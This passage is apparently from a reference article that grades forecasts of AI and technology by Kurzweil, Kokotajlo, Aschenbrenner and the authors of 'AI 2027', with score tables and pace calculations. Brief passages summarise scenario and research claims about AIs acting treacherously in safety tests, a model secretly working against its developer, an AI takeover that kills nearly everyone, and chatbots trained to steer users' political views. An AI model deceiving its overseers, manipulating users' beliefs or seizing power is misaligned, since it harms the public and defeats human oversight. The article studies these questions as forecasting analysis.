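| People routinely wear 3D displays in glasses or lenses | On sale, uncommon | 0 | 0 | Over 7 years | 3 |
| Booths that fully simulate touch are widely available | Never came | 0 | 0 | Over 7 years | 5 |

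The score rises from 4 of 16 points (25%) in 2019 to 8 of 16 (50%) in 2026. Some of the dates are debatable. For example, the companion app Replika opened in 2017, so a lenient grader could say the related prediction came true on time.

The fourth statement concerns the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 people would often report that a computer had passed, but that informed observers would deny the tests were rigorous. That describes 2023 well but is now out of date, because judges in more careful tests have often mistaken language models for people.

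### Was Kurzweil right but early?

Kurzweil argues that being wrong by a few years should not matter, because his critics expected him to be wrong by centuries. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he asks whose vision of the future would then have been correct. His argument is reasonable for human-like conversation. By his account, about 80% of the several hundred experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought human-level AI would take a hundred years.

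The argument doesn't extend to the whole book. Armstrong suggested regrading the 2019 statements in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years too early, and in 2039, in case he expected progress to be twice as fast as it was. Neither pattern fits so far, because four of the eight statements came true within five years. The predictions for 2009 weren't all late by the same amount either. A supercomputer with a peak speed of 20 million billion calculations a second arrived in 2012, three years late. The trillion-dollar company Kurzweil predicted west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon line was nine years late, if Amazon's brief peak in 2018 counts. Translating telephones were about 15 years late, and people still don't dictate most of their text.

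Translation also shows how repeating a forecast can make it look more accurate, since one of the dates will eventually be close. Kurzweil predicted machine translation for the early 2000s in a 1990 book, then for 2009, then in a better form for 2019. The last date was off by only five years.

A reader of Armstrong's 2013 post thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did better on software. The eight statements fit this pattern. The four that came true needed only better software on phones people already owned. Most of these relied on language models, so they are hardly four separate successes. The four that failed needed new equipment or a change of habit.

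Computing power explains less than Kurzweil expected. His $4,000 is about $8,000 in today's money, which would buy a computer with three of Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics cards at their 2025 launch price. At ordinary precision, the three cards do about 300 trillion calculations a second, roughly a sixtieth of his target. With the much coarser arithmetic that AI programs can use, Nvidia's figures come to about half the target, which supports Luu's complaint that "calculations per second" is undefined. Computers can hold human-like conversations anyway, because the programs run in data centres that millions of people share. Display glasses need far less computing power, but most people still don't wear them.

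### The four tests

Four of the eight technologies and habits had arrived by late 2026. The eight are not a random sample, since they leave out most of what Kurzweil wrote about medicine, where he did badly, and about privacy, where he did well.

The four that arrived have pace multipliers from 0.8 to 0.87, all within Mullins's 30% margin. The other four have multipliers below 0.74. In the 2009 portrait, the multiplier is 0.77 for the supercomputer, 0.53 for the trillion-dollar company and 0.4 for the translating telephone.

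Kurzweil gave no order within a portrait, so only events from different portraits can be compared. Pairing those three events for 2009 with three for 2019 (assistants' personalities, companions and the disputed Turing tests) gives nine pairs, of which six (67%) happened in the forecast order. A random ordering does at least that well 35% of the time. The score leaves out the book's largest ordering error, which was to expect reliable household robots everywhere by 2019 and machines that create significant new knowledge almost unaided only by 2029. AI systems already prove new mathematical theorems, while most homes have at best a robot vacuum cleaner.

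Of Kurzweil's predictions about technology's effects, graders rated as most accurate that an underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a political issue even as people used near-unbreakable encryption. Armstrong argues that both were far from obvious in 1999, when many people expected utopian change. Kurzweil was badly wrong about health, expecting life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019. He was more perceptive about simulated companions. In the conversation set in 2019, the woman says that her nephew Stephen worries her sister. He spends nearly all his time in virtual reality and seems to avoid real people even there, and Kurzweil suggests that simulated people are more accommodating.

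## Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 account of AI up to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, wrote his own year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 looks like*. He posted it on 6 August 2021, almost 16 months before ChatGPT came out. When Collier reread it for the interview with him in 2026, she found its predictions "frighteningly accurate".

Kokotajlo wrote this account for a workshop on vignettes, short stories about how AI might develop. He worked forward from 2022 because, he argued, most storytellers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. When a detail seemed implausible but he could think of nothing better, he kept it. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story, and he challenged anyone who held this against him to show an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

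With this method, an early mistake can affect every later year. Kokotajlo predicted that the shortage of AI chips would ease in 2024, so he called the 2026 shortage "new". He also predicted that AI would master a board game in 2025, and he based the AI assistants of 2026 on that success.

### The story, year by year

In Kokotajlo's account of 2022, AI companies replace GPT-3, the leading language model of 2021, with models that also learn from images and video. They train these models further to answer questions and hold conversations. The chatbots are erratic, but fun enough that people pay for them. Programmers also begin to build "bureaucracies", which split a task, such as finding and buying a USB stick, among several calls to a model.

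In the account, the largest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each takes a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and earns the money back within a year or so. Investors fund many start-ups whose products mostly don't work yet. Self-driving cars and delivery drones still seem far off.

In 2024 companies refine their models instead of training much bigger ones, and enthusiasm fades. New factories ease the chip shortage, while the United States and China use export controls and tariffs to fight over chips. Models can write notes to themselves during a long task, but they lose track of what they are doing. Russia, political campaigns and social networks use AI to change people's opinions.

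In Kokotajlo's account, AI matches expert players of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with and betray each other, in 2025. Developers do this by combining a language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at a task. They also let models run longer before answering instead of making them bigger. Safety researchers set traps to see whether AIs will act treacherously, but the results are so mixed that people can use them to support almost any conclusion.

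In Kokotajlo's account, the same methods have produced assistants that do valuable work by 2026. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly. The stock market is booming and there is another chip shortage, but the world economy grows no faster than before. Chatbots talk about their feelings because users find denials boring. The internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda.

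Kokotajlo also drafted part of 2027, in which AI takes over, but he found it hard to write and published only the earlier years. The published story leaves out his boldest claims, so it probably scores higher than the full story would.

### Spicer's grading

Jonny Spicer graded the predictions for 2022 to 2024 on Arb's scales in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He reports spending about an hour, relying mostly on intuition and searching the web when particularly unsure. The means for each year and for the summed rows are this reference's own calculations.

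| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Claims | Mean correctness (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Sum of the rows | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |
| Totals as Spicer printed them | 19 | 8 | 6 | 35 | 1.43 |

The printed totals of 19, 8 and 6 add up to 33, not 35. A reader who noticed this proposed 37, which is also wrong. Spicer found 33 claims by hand and two more with the help of a language model, so perhaps the extra two went into the rows but not into the totals. The mean of 1.43 doesn't match the rows either, since it would require 50 points from 35 claims and the rows add up to only 47. Spicer changed several scores after showing them to a colleague, and may not have updated the mean.

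Counted row by row, 19 of 26 claims (73%) were right if near misses are left out, and 54% were right if near misses count as wrong. Arb's three science-fiction writers scored 44% and 37% on the same two measures. Spicer also compares Kokotajlo's mean of 1.43 with Asimov's 0.82, but calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. Kokotajlo's graded claims were about events less than three and a half years ahead.

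Asimov's successful predictions were also harder on average. Spicer gives Kokotajlo a mean smartness (correctness times difficulty) of 3.37 and Asimov 2.50. Dividing mean smartness by mean correctness gives the average difficulty of each forecaster's claims, weighted by correctness, which is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov.

The scores fall steeply from year to year. The 2024 claims earned 56% of the possible points, about the same as the State of AI Report's 57% for its one-year forecasts, though those forecasts may be harder because they tend to be about unlikely events.

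Spicer was most impressed by three claims: that revenue would cover training costs in 2023, that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024, and that the largest training run would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. A reader pointed out that xAI trained its Grok-2 model in 2024 with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Spicer thought the worst claims were that enthusiasm would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed capable of making chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

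### Kokotajlo's own verdict

Kokotajlo is proudest of predicting the sequence from chatbots to agents. He told Collier that at each point he had asked what the obvious next step was. Developers can train a text-predicting model to write well, which gives them a chatbot. They can then train the chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, and finally have several models call on each other and check each other's work. The companies took these steps in this order. Kokotajlo thinks he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

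Collier also credits him with the claim about revenue. OpenAI's annual revenue rate passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, and the leading models had cost more than $100 million to train. AI was not necessarily profitable, since OpenAI also had to pay its staff and run its models for millions of users.

Kokotajlo agrees that he overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He also agrees that some substantially bigger models came out in 2024, although Spicer had praised the claim that none did. Marking that claim wrong would lower the mean from 1.34 to 1.29.

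Kokotajlo also overestimated the importance of games. He predicted that AI would match good Diplomacy players in 2025. Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, but only against people who didn't know they were playing a machine, and Kokotajlo thinks they could have tricked it if they had known. Companies then trained their agents on coding, mathematics and web research instead of games. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He says he should have done some rough arithmetic, because processing video is very expensive and the feature would bring in little revenue.

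Collier suggested that people who are bullish on AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had predicted no self-driving cars. But that prediction was too pessimistic, since Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities by 2025.

### AI propaganda and persuasion

Kokotajlo's largest miss was his forecast about propaganda, which spans three years of the story. In the story's 2024, campaigns train models on opinion polls to find out which content moves people towards a given view, and Russia uses language models to flood social media. Companies train chatbots to steer users towards "better views". By 2026 these practices are normal, and the laws against them are patchy and poorly enforced.

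Many other people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 election. Experts had described it as the first "AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). But the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found only $50,000 worth of AI-generated ads in that election cycle. For the 2026 midterms it found 220 such ads, worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project says this is almost certainly an underestimate because AI content is hard to detect.

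AI campaigning arrived about two years late and in a cruder form than Kokotajlo described. One advertisement used a fake picture of a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton. Making such a picture cheaply is very different from training a model on voters' reactions, and nothing in these figures suggests that campaigns train such models.

Foreign propaganda has also become easier to produce while cooperation between the federal government and the states has weakened, according to DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. This is much smaller than what the story describes for 2024, when AI helps to spread much of the political content on American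 social media.

Chatbots have turned out less partisan than Kokotajlo feared. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. Most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Pushing back on a falsehood nudges the user, but it doesn't show that companies reward chatbots for changing people's minds.

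Campaigns have also begun trying to influence chatbots' answers, which Kokotajlo did not foresee. Run for Something, an advocacy group on the left, has a tool that tracks models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. Xinhua cites a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this". He thinks he extrapolated from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to help the left. Since then some have switched sides, and others have become more neutral. A company would also struggle to reward a chatbot for changing someone's mind, because it would be hard to measure whether the chatbot had done so.

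Kokotajlo still thinks it possible that AI propaganda is as powerful as he predicted and that nobody has noticed because the people running it would hide it. That may be true, but we can't count the prediction as accurate if the evidence would look the same whether it was true or false. He also said he would have expected a whistleblower by now.

### The claims for 2025 and 2026

The next table gives this reference's own grades for 17 claims, using Arb's scales. "Technical" claims are about what AI systems can do, how they behave and how developers build them. "Social" claims are about users, business, law and politics. Outcomes without a source in the text are based on Kokotajlo's interview or on general knowledge.

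| Year | Claim | Kind | What happened | Correct | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy like an expert | Technical | It did in 2022, with a caveat | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | A million people take up online Diplomacy | Social | No | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | Developers prefer longer running to bigger models | Technical | Yes, from 2024 | 2 | 4 |
| 2025 | Reinforcement learning turns language models into agents | Technical | Yes | 2 | 3 |
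| 2025 | Training a given model costs 1% of what it did in 2020 | Technical | Costs fell faster | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | AIs act treacherously in some tests, and people argue over what it means | Technical | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 | A popular post on the forum LessWrong turns out to be mostly AI-written | Technical | Apparently not | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | Assistants do valuable work | Technical | Yes, above all in coding | 2 | 3 |
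| 2026 | Training on games gives assistants their skills | Technical | Other tasks did | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | Assistants play video games with users | Technical | Not a common product | 0 | 4 |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions use chatbots regularly | Social | Yes, then over a billion | 2 | 4 |
| 2026 | AI has not sped up world economic growth | Social | Growth stayed near 3% | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 | Chips are short and money pours into factories | Social | Yes, though the shortage never ended | 2 | 3 |
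| 2026 | Propaganda is tuned to its audience's reactions | Social | Cheap fakes spread, but tuning is unproven | 1 | 3 |
| 2026 | Laws against AI propaganda are patchy | Social | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 | The internet splits into political territories | Social | Only slightly | 0 | 4 |
| 2026 | Chatbots discuss their feelings instead of denying them | Technical | Some do | 1 | 4 |

The claims score 20 of 34 points (59%). The mean score per claim is 1.14 for 2025 and 1.20 for 2026, close to Spicer's 1.13 for 2024. The decline from 2022 to 2024 seems to have levelled off, though the two sets of grades differ in both graders and choice of claims.

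Kokotajlo's prediction of "hundreds of millions" of users was right early in 2026 but too low by the end of the year. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that the company announced passing a billion active users in July. By December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI gave this figure at a briefing about expanding its personal AI agent, a kind of assistant that the AI Futures Project notes had been slow to catch on in 2025.

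The training-cost claim was also too cautious. Kokotajlo expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to each cut costs about tenfold between 2020 and 2025, based on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A comment on the AI Futures Project's grading quotes an estimate that algorithms improved by 200% a year, instead of Cotra's 30%. At 200% a year, algorithms would improve 243-fold (3⁵) in five years.

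For the later years, Kokotajlo's claims about society did better than his technical claims. In the table, the social claims score 9 of 14 points (64%) and the technical ones 11 of 20 (55%). Leaving out the four claims about games raises the scores to 75% and 71%, so games alone don't explain the difference. Spicer had the impression that for 2022 to 2024 the specific technical claims did better than the social ones.

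The three social claims about users, growth and chips scored all 6 possible points, while the three about propaganda and the internet scored 3 of 6. Kokotajlo seems to have been good at predicting AI's commercial success and poor at predicting its political effects, though with so few claims, one changed verdict would move these scores a lot. He also mentions "Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris did become the Democratic candidate, but she lost.

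### Luck, generous grading and inside knowledge

One reason to discount the score is that people remember this story because it did well. If every claim for 2022 to 2024 had even odds and the claims were independent, the chance of getting at least 19 of 26 right would be about 1.4%, or one story in 70. Kokotajlo considered stories like this neglected in 2021, and there were probably far fewer than 70 that were as detailed. But the claims are not independent, since correctly guessing that chatbots would take off makes several other claims more likely to be right. A score this high is therefore more likely to happen by luck than the calculation suggests.

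A less famous forecast gives some idea of how accurate such predictions normally are. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, is another author's self-assessment of a similar timeline. After one correction, 11 of its 31 predictions have an A, 9 a B or a C, and 11 a D or an F. Counting an A as right and a B or C as half right gives 50%, against 67% for Kokotajlo's first three years. The author marked generously, with one A for predicting that the sun would rise, and readers objected to some of the A grades. Unlike Kokotajlo, this author expected AI to advance faster than it did.

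News reports also tend to pick out single correct predictions, which are weak evidence of a forecaster's overall accuracy. For example, the Time article *Dan Hendrycks* reports that Hendrycks, then a doctoral student in computer science, predicted in 2021 that Elon Musk would re-enter the race to build safe advanced AI in 2023. Musk launched xAI that July.

Kokotajlo also made a list of lighter, seldom quoted forecasts for 2026. He expected annual sales of virtual-reality headsets to grow tenfold and Tesla to sell 3.5 million cars a year, and neither has come close. But he was right that Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, would complete a successful human trial, and that prediction markets would grow enormously. He warned that the list was probably too optimistic.

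Some of the grading may have been generous. Spicer counted statements as vague as "the hype is building" as claims, and changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. Lifland didn't check every score and doesn't endorse them all. Scott Alexander, who volunteered on *AI 2027*, went further in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. Alexander also dated Kokotajlo's story to two years before ChatGPT, which overstates the gap by about eight months.

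But graders have been both too harsh and too lenient. One reader thought the claim about fading enthusiasm, one of the two that Spicer liked least, was exactly right. Kokotajlo graded his own prediction about bigger models more strictly than Spicer did. He has also conceded that he expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

Inside knowledge explains much of Kokotajlo's success better than luck does. He wrote the story while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, about a year before he joined OpenAI. But he knew people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he recalls that they found the story about right. If so, many of his technical claims deserve a difficulty of 2 on Arb's scale, the score for things that most experts already expected.

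Kokotajlo's story roughly matched what insiders expected in 2021, which reduces the credit for foresight more than the story's usefulness. Most people then had never talked to a language model, and they could have learned from the story what insiders expected.

### The four tests

Most of the main technologies Kokotajlo predicted arrived: paid chatbots, models that reason at length, and agents that do useful work. AI companions that play video games with their users have not become common, and neither have separate political internets.

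The table shows eight events from the story. The pace multipliers use the middle of a forecast year where Kokotajlo gave no month.

| Event | Forecast | Happened | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots become popular | 2022 | November 2022 | On time |
| Revenue covers training costs | 2023 | 2023 | On time |
| The US restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | October 2022 | 2.5 |
| Campaigns use AI on a large scale | 2024 | 2026 | 0.6 |
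| AI plays Diplomacy well | 2025 | November 2022 | 3.0 |
| Models run longer before answering | 2025 | September 2024 | 1.3 |
| Assistants do valuable work | 2026 | 2025, in coding | 1.3 |
| Hundreds of millions use chatbots | 2026 | August 2024 | 1.6 |

Five of the eight events came earlier than forecast and only one came later. Kurzweil and "The Long Boom" mostly made the opposite mistake, forecasting events too early. The easing of the chip shortage hasn't happened, so it isn't in the table, and its multiplier is below 0.6.

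Kokotajlo's forecast of the order of events was less accurate than the story's reputation suggests. Excluding pairs of events forecast for the same year, 16 of 25 pairs (64%) happened in the forecast order. A random ordering does at least that well about 23% of the time. Four of the nine wrong pairs involve the political campaigns event. Without it, 14 of 19 pairs (74%) are in the right order, which a random ordering would match or beat about 11% of the time. Another four pairs are wrong because the export controls and the Diplomacy system came before ChatGPT. His main technical sequence, from chatbots to reasoning to agents, did happen in order.

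Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI would be enormously popular, attract huge amounts of money and leave world economic growth about where it was, but he was wrong that it would soon reshape politics by steering what people believe.

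## Two forecasts of superhuman AI by 2027

Kokotajlo's 2021 story left out the chapter in which AI takes over in 2027. Two later forecasts covered that year and reached far more readers. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In April 2025 *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, described month by month how such AI might arrive and what would follow. Because 2027 is still a few weeks away, graders can check only the early steps of both forecasts.

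### Aschenbrenner's essay

Aschenbrenner extrapolated from two trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, and better algorithms were providing a similar gain. Together, these gains multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year, and by about 10,000 in four years. He thought a comparable increase had separated GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, from GPT-4, and that another would produce automated AI researchers by 2027.

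The rest of the essay predicts that automated researchers will cause an intelligence explosion, or very fast progress that feeds on itself, between 2027 and 2029. It also predicts that investment will head towards a trillion dollars, open models will fade, and the American government will start a formal AI project by 2027 or 2028.

The essay has two scorecards from 2026, one from March and one from its two-year mark. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did much of the research for both. In the table below, the middle column gives the second scorecard's verdicts and the last column gives this reference's update.

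| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track | On track |
| Effective compute grows tenfold a year | On track | On track |
| Investment heads for a trillion dollars | Ahead of forecast | Ahead of forecast |
| Open models fade | Wrong | Wrong |
| AI does an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open | Open, but likelier |
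| The US government launches an AI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | Open, no project yet |
| Intelligence explosion, 2027 to 2029 | Too early | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early | Too early |

Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong about open models, which anyone can download and run. He thought that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. Instead, Chinese companies released open models three to six months behind the best American ones, at a fraction of the price. His forecast holds if he meant only that the very best models would stay private, but his policy advice depends on the broader reading. About a third of that advice concerns locking down the laboratories, and secrecy delays a rival only briefly if it can download something nearly as good a few months later. Some of the Chinese models may owe their quality to training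 on American models' answers. Chinese companies would then deserve less of the credit, but this would be further evidence against a lasting lead.

Aschenbrenner also expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. Reports that spring put OpenAI at just over $25 billion and Anthropic at almost $20 billion. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, it would pass $100 billion in about November 2026, or in March 2027 if growth slowed to fivefold. If these projections hold, the pace multiplier would be 0.7 to 0.8, a fairly small error of timing.

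### The story in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people. They said their "goal is predictive accuracy", so strict grading is fairer here than for the Joneses or *EPIC 2014*.

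The leading company in the story is a fictional one called OpenBrain. In 2025 it builds the world's largest data centres and trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 needed. In early 2026 Agent-1 speeds up the company's research. In mid-2026 the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, and late in the year AI starts to take junior programmers' jobs.

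In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better, faster and more cheaply than the best human programmers. By September its AI outdoes the best human researchers, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent. In October someone leaks evidence that the newest model may be working against the company, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds safer models, and a small group of company leaders and officials ends up with enormous power.

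When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, but their median forecasts were later. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely year, and Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten that changing the dates would have been annoying. The other authors' medians fell later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean an 80% chance that events would go more slowly.

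A forecaster with Kokotajlo's median should expect reality to move at roughly 70% of the story's speed. From April 2025, it is 27 months to the middle of 2027, the story's date, and 39 months to the middle of 2028, his median year, for a ratio of about 0.69. Someone whose median was 2031 should expect about 36%.

### What the authors found in February 2026

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story's claims about 2025. Numerical measures were moving at roughly 65% of the forecast pace, but most qualitative claims were on pace.

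The 65% depends on how the group combined 15 figures, seven of which concern computing power. It sorted them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 figures themselves have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping can lower the result. Suppose seven computing figures are exactly on pace and the eight others are at half pace. The simple average is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73%. If computing forms one category and the eight others form four, the average of the categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%.

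The group prefers the category average because it is mainly uncertain about what a given amount of computing power can achieve, not how much companies will buy. That is a good reason, and the choice made the group's own forecast look worse. Still, the gap between 58% and 84% is too wide to treat 65% as a precise measurement.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
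| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Coding time horizon, against the published curve | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Coding time horizon, against the intended curve | 1.0 | 1.04 |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that models try to fix. The best score was 72% when the forecast was written, so the forecast implied a rise of 13 points in a few months. The actual rise was 2.5 points. The valuation took six months from publication to reach the predicted level instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace.

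The time horizon forecast is harder to grade because the published graph contained an error. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. The forecasters modelled the horizon at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Real progress was slightly ahead of a central run of that model, with a multiplier of 1.04, but the published graph mistakenly showed a steeper curve, against which the multiplier is 0.66. The forecasters reported both figures. The published forecast should be graded at 0.66, since readers saw that curve, while 1.04 is the figure to use for judging whether the method works.

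The weakest result was for the speed-up that AI gives to software research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this was at only 17% of the forecast by the group's own estimate. It argued that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. This objection is serious because all the story's events in 2027 depend on AI speeding up research. Part of the gap came from the group's high starting estimate. In a METR trial, experienced programmers had worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools.

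The qualitative claims did better, including the one about coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. The story was wrong about competition. It has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group estimates that the leading American company was no more than two months ahead. A reader objected that the group never named that company, which makes the grade hard to check. The reader would also have given only a B or B- to the claim that companies update models "frequently", since the word could mean every day or every few months.

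### Stretching the calendar

The group used the multiplier to move the story's dates. The takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, fills 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025, and December 2027 is 32 months after it. Dividing by 0.65 gives:

21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027
32/0.65 ≈ 49 months, or May 2029

This matches the range the group published, late 2027 to mid-2029. The stretch also lengthens the takeoff itself from 11 months to about 17.

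The calculation assumes that events will keep following the scenario at 65% of its pace, although the group had less than a year of evidence. It also assumes that the automation of research will proceed at this same pace, which is an average across measures such as revenue and benchmark scores. The group did not believe the second assumption. It expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly later in the decade, and adjusting for this gave a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

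In August the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the forecast pace. Part of the increase came from a change in method, as the group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, though it also dropped computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. At 75% of the forecast pace, an event forecast for January 2027 would happen in August 2027, close to the group's own forecast of "mid-2027" for an Automated Coder.

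### Faster progress in late 2026

The research speed-up then went from the story's weakest measure to one of its strongest. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

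The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. One way to get this figure is to treat 80% of a doubling as 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The story reaches this level after 24 months, in about April 2027. In reality, it took 19 months, five months less and about 1.26 times as fast.

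The story's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 covers only software research, so it is not directly comparable with this one. Progress also comes from growing computing power, which AI speeds up much less. If software supplied half of all progress, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall speed-up of 1.7, since 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7.

METR also found faster progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI had published the prediction error of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own falling curve in reply, in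 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He notes that this measure does not capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve problems.

Both accelerations may have more mundane explanations. gw (2026), in the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that fixing the problem let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once, together with computing power it had not yet used. nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), makes a similar argument about Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants for that because they were not good enough. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models doubled in late 2025, which could be the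 same one-off gain arriving later.

A one-off gain leaves progress at a faster but steady rate, while AI-driven research should make progress keep accelerating, as the story requires for 2027. METR's evidence favours AI as the main cause at Anthropic, but it covers one company over a short period. The data so far support the story's pace in 2026 better than the acceleration it predicts through 2027.

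### The claims for 2026

The table gives this reference's own grades for ten claims, using Arb's scales. The last claim is set in January 2027 in the scenario, but its outcome is already known. The claims about the Pentagon and withheld models come from the scenario's later chapters, and their grades are based partly on general knowledge.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Correct | Difficulty |
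|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates much of the coding at leading companies | It does | 2 | 3 |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | About that or more at Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year | Ahead of the story's path | 2 | 3 |
| The leading company is worth $2.5 trillion | Behind when last graded | Open | 4 |
| AI completes three-week coding tasks 80% of the time | Only on some kinds of task | 1 | 4 |
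| China merges its AI projects | No sign of it | 0 | 4 |
| The best Chinese models are six months behind | About seven months | 2 | 2 |
| The leading company is secure against criminal hackers and insiders | Not against AI agents | 0 | 3 |
| The Pentagon contracts with the leading company | Yes, from June 2025 | 2 | 2 |
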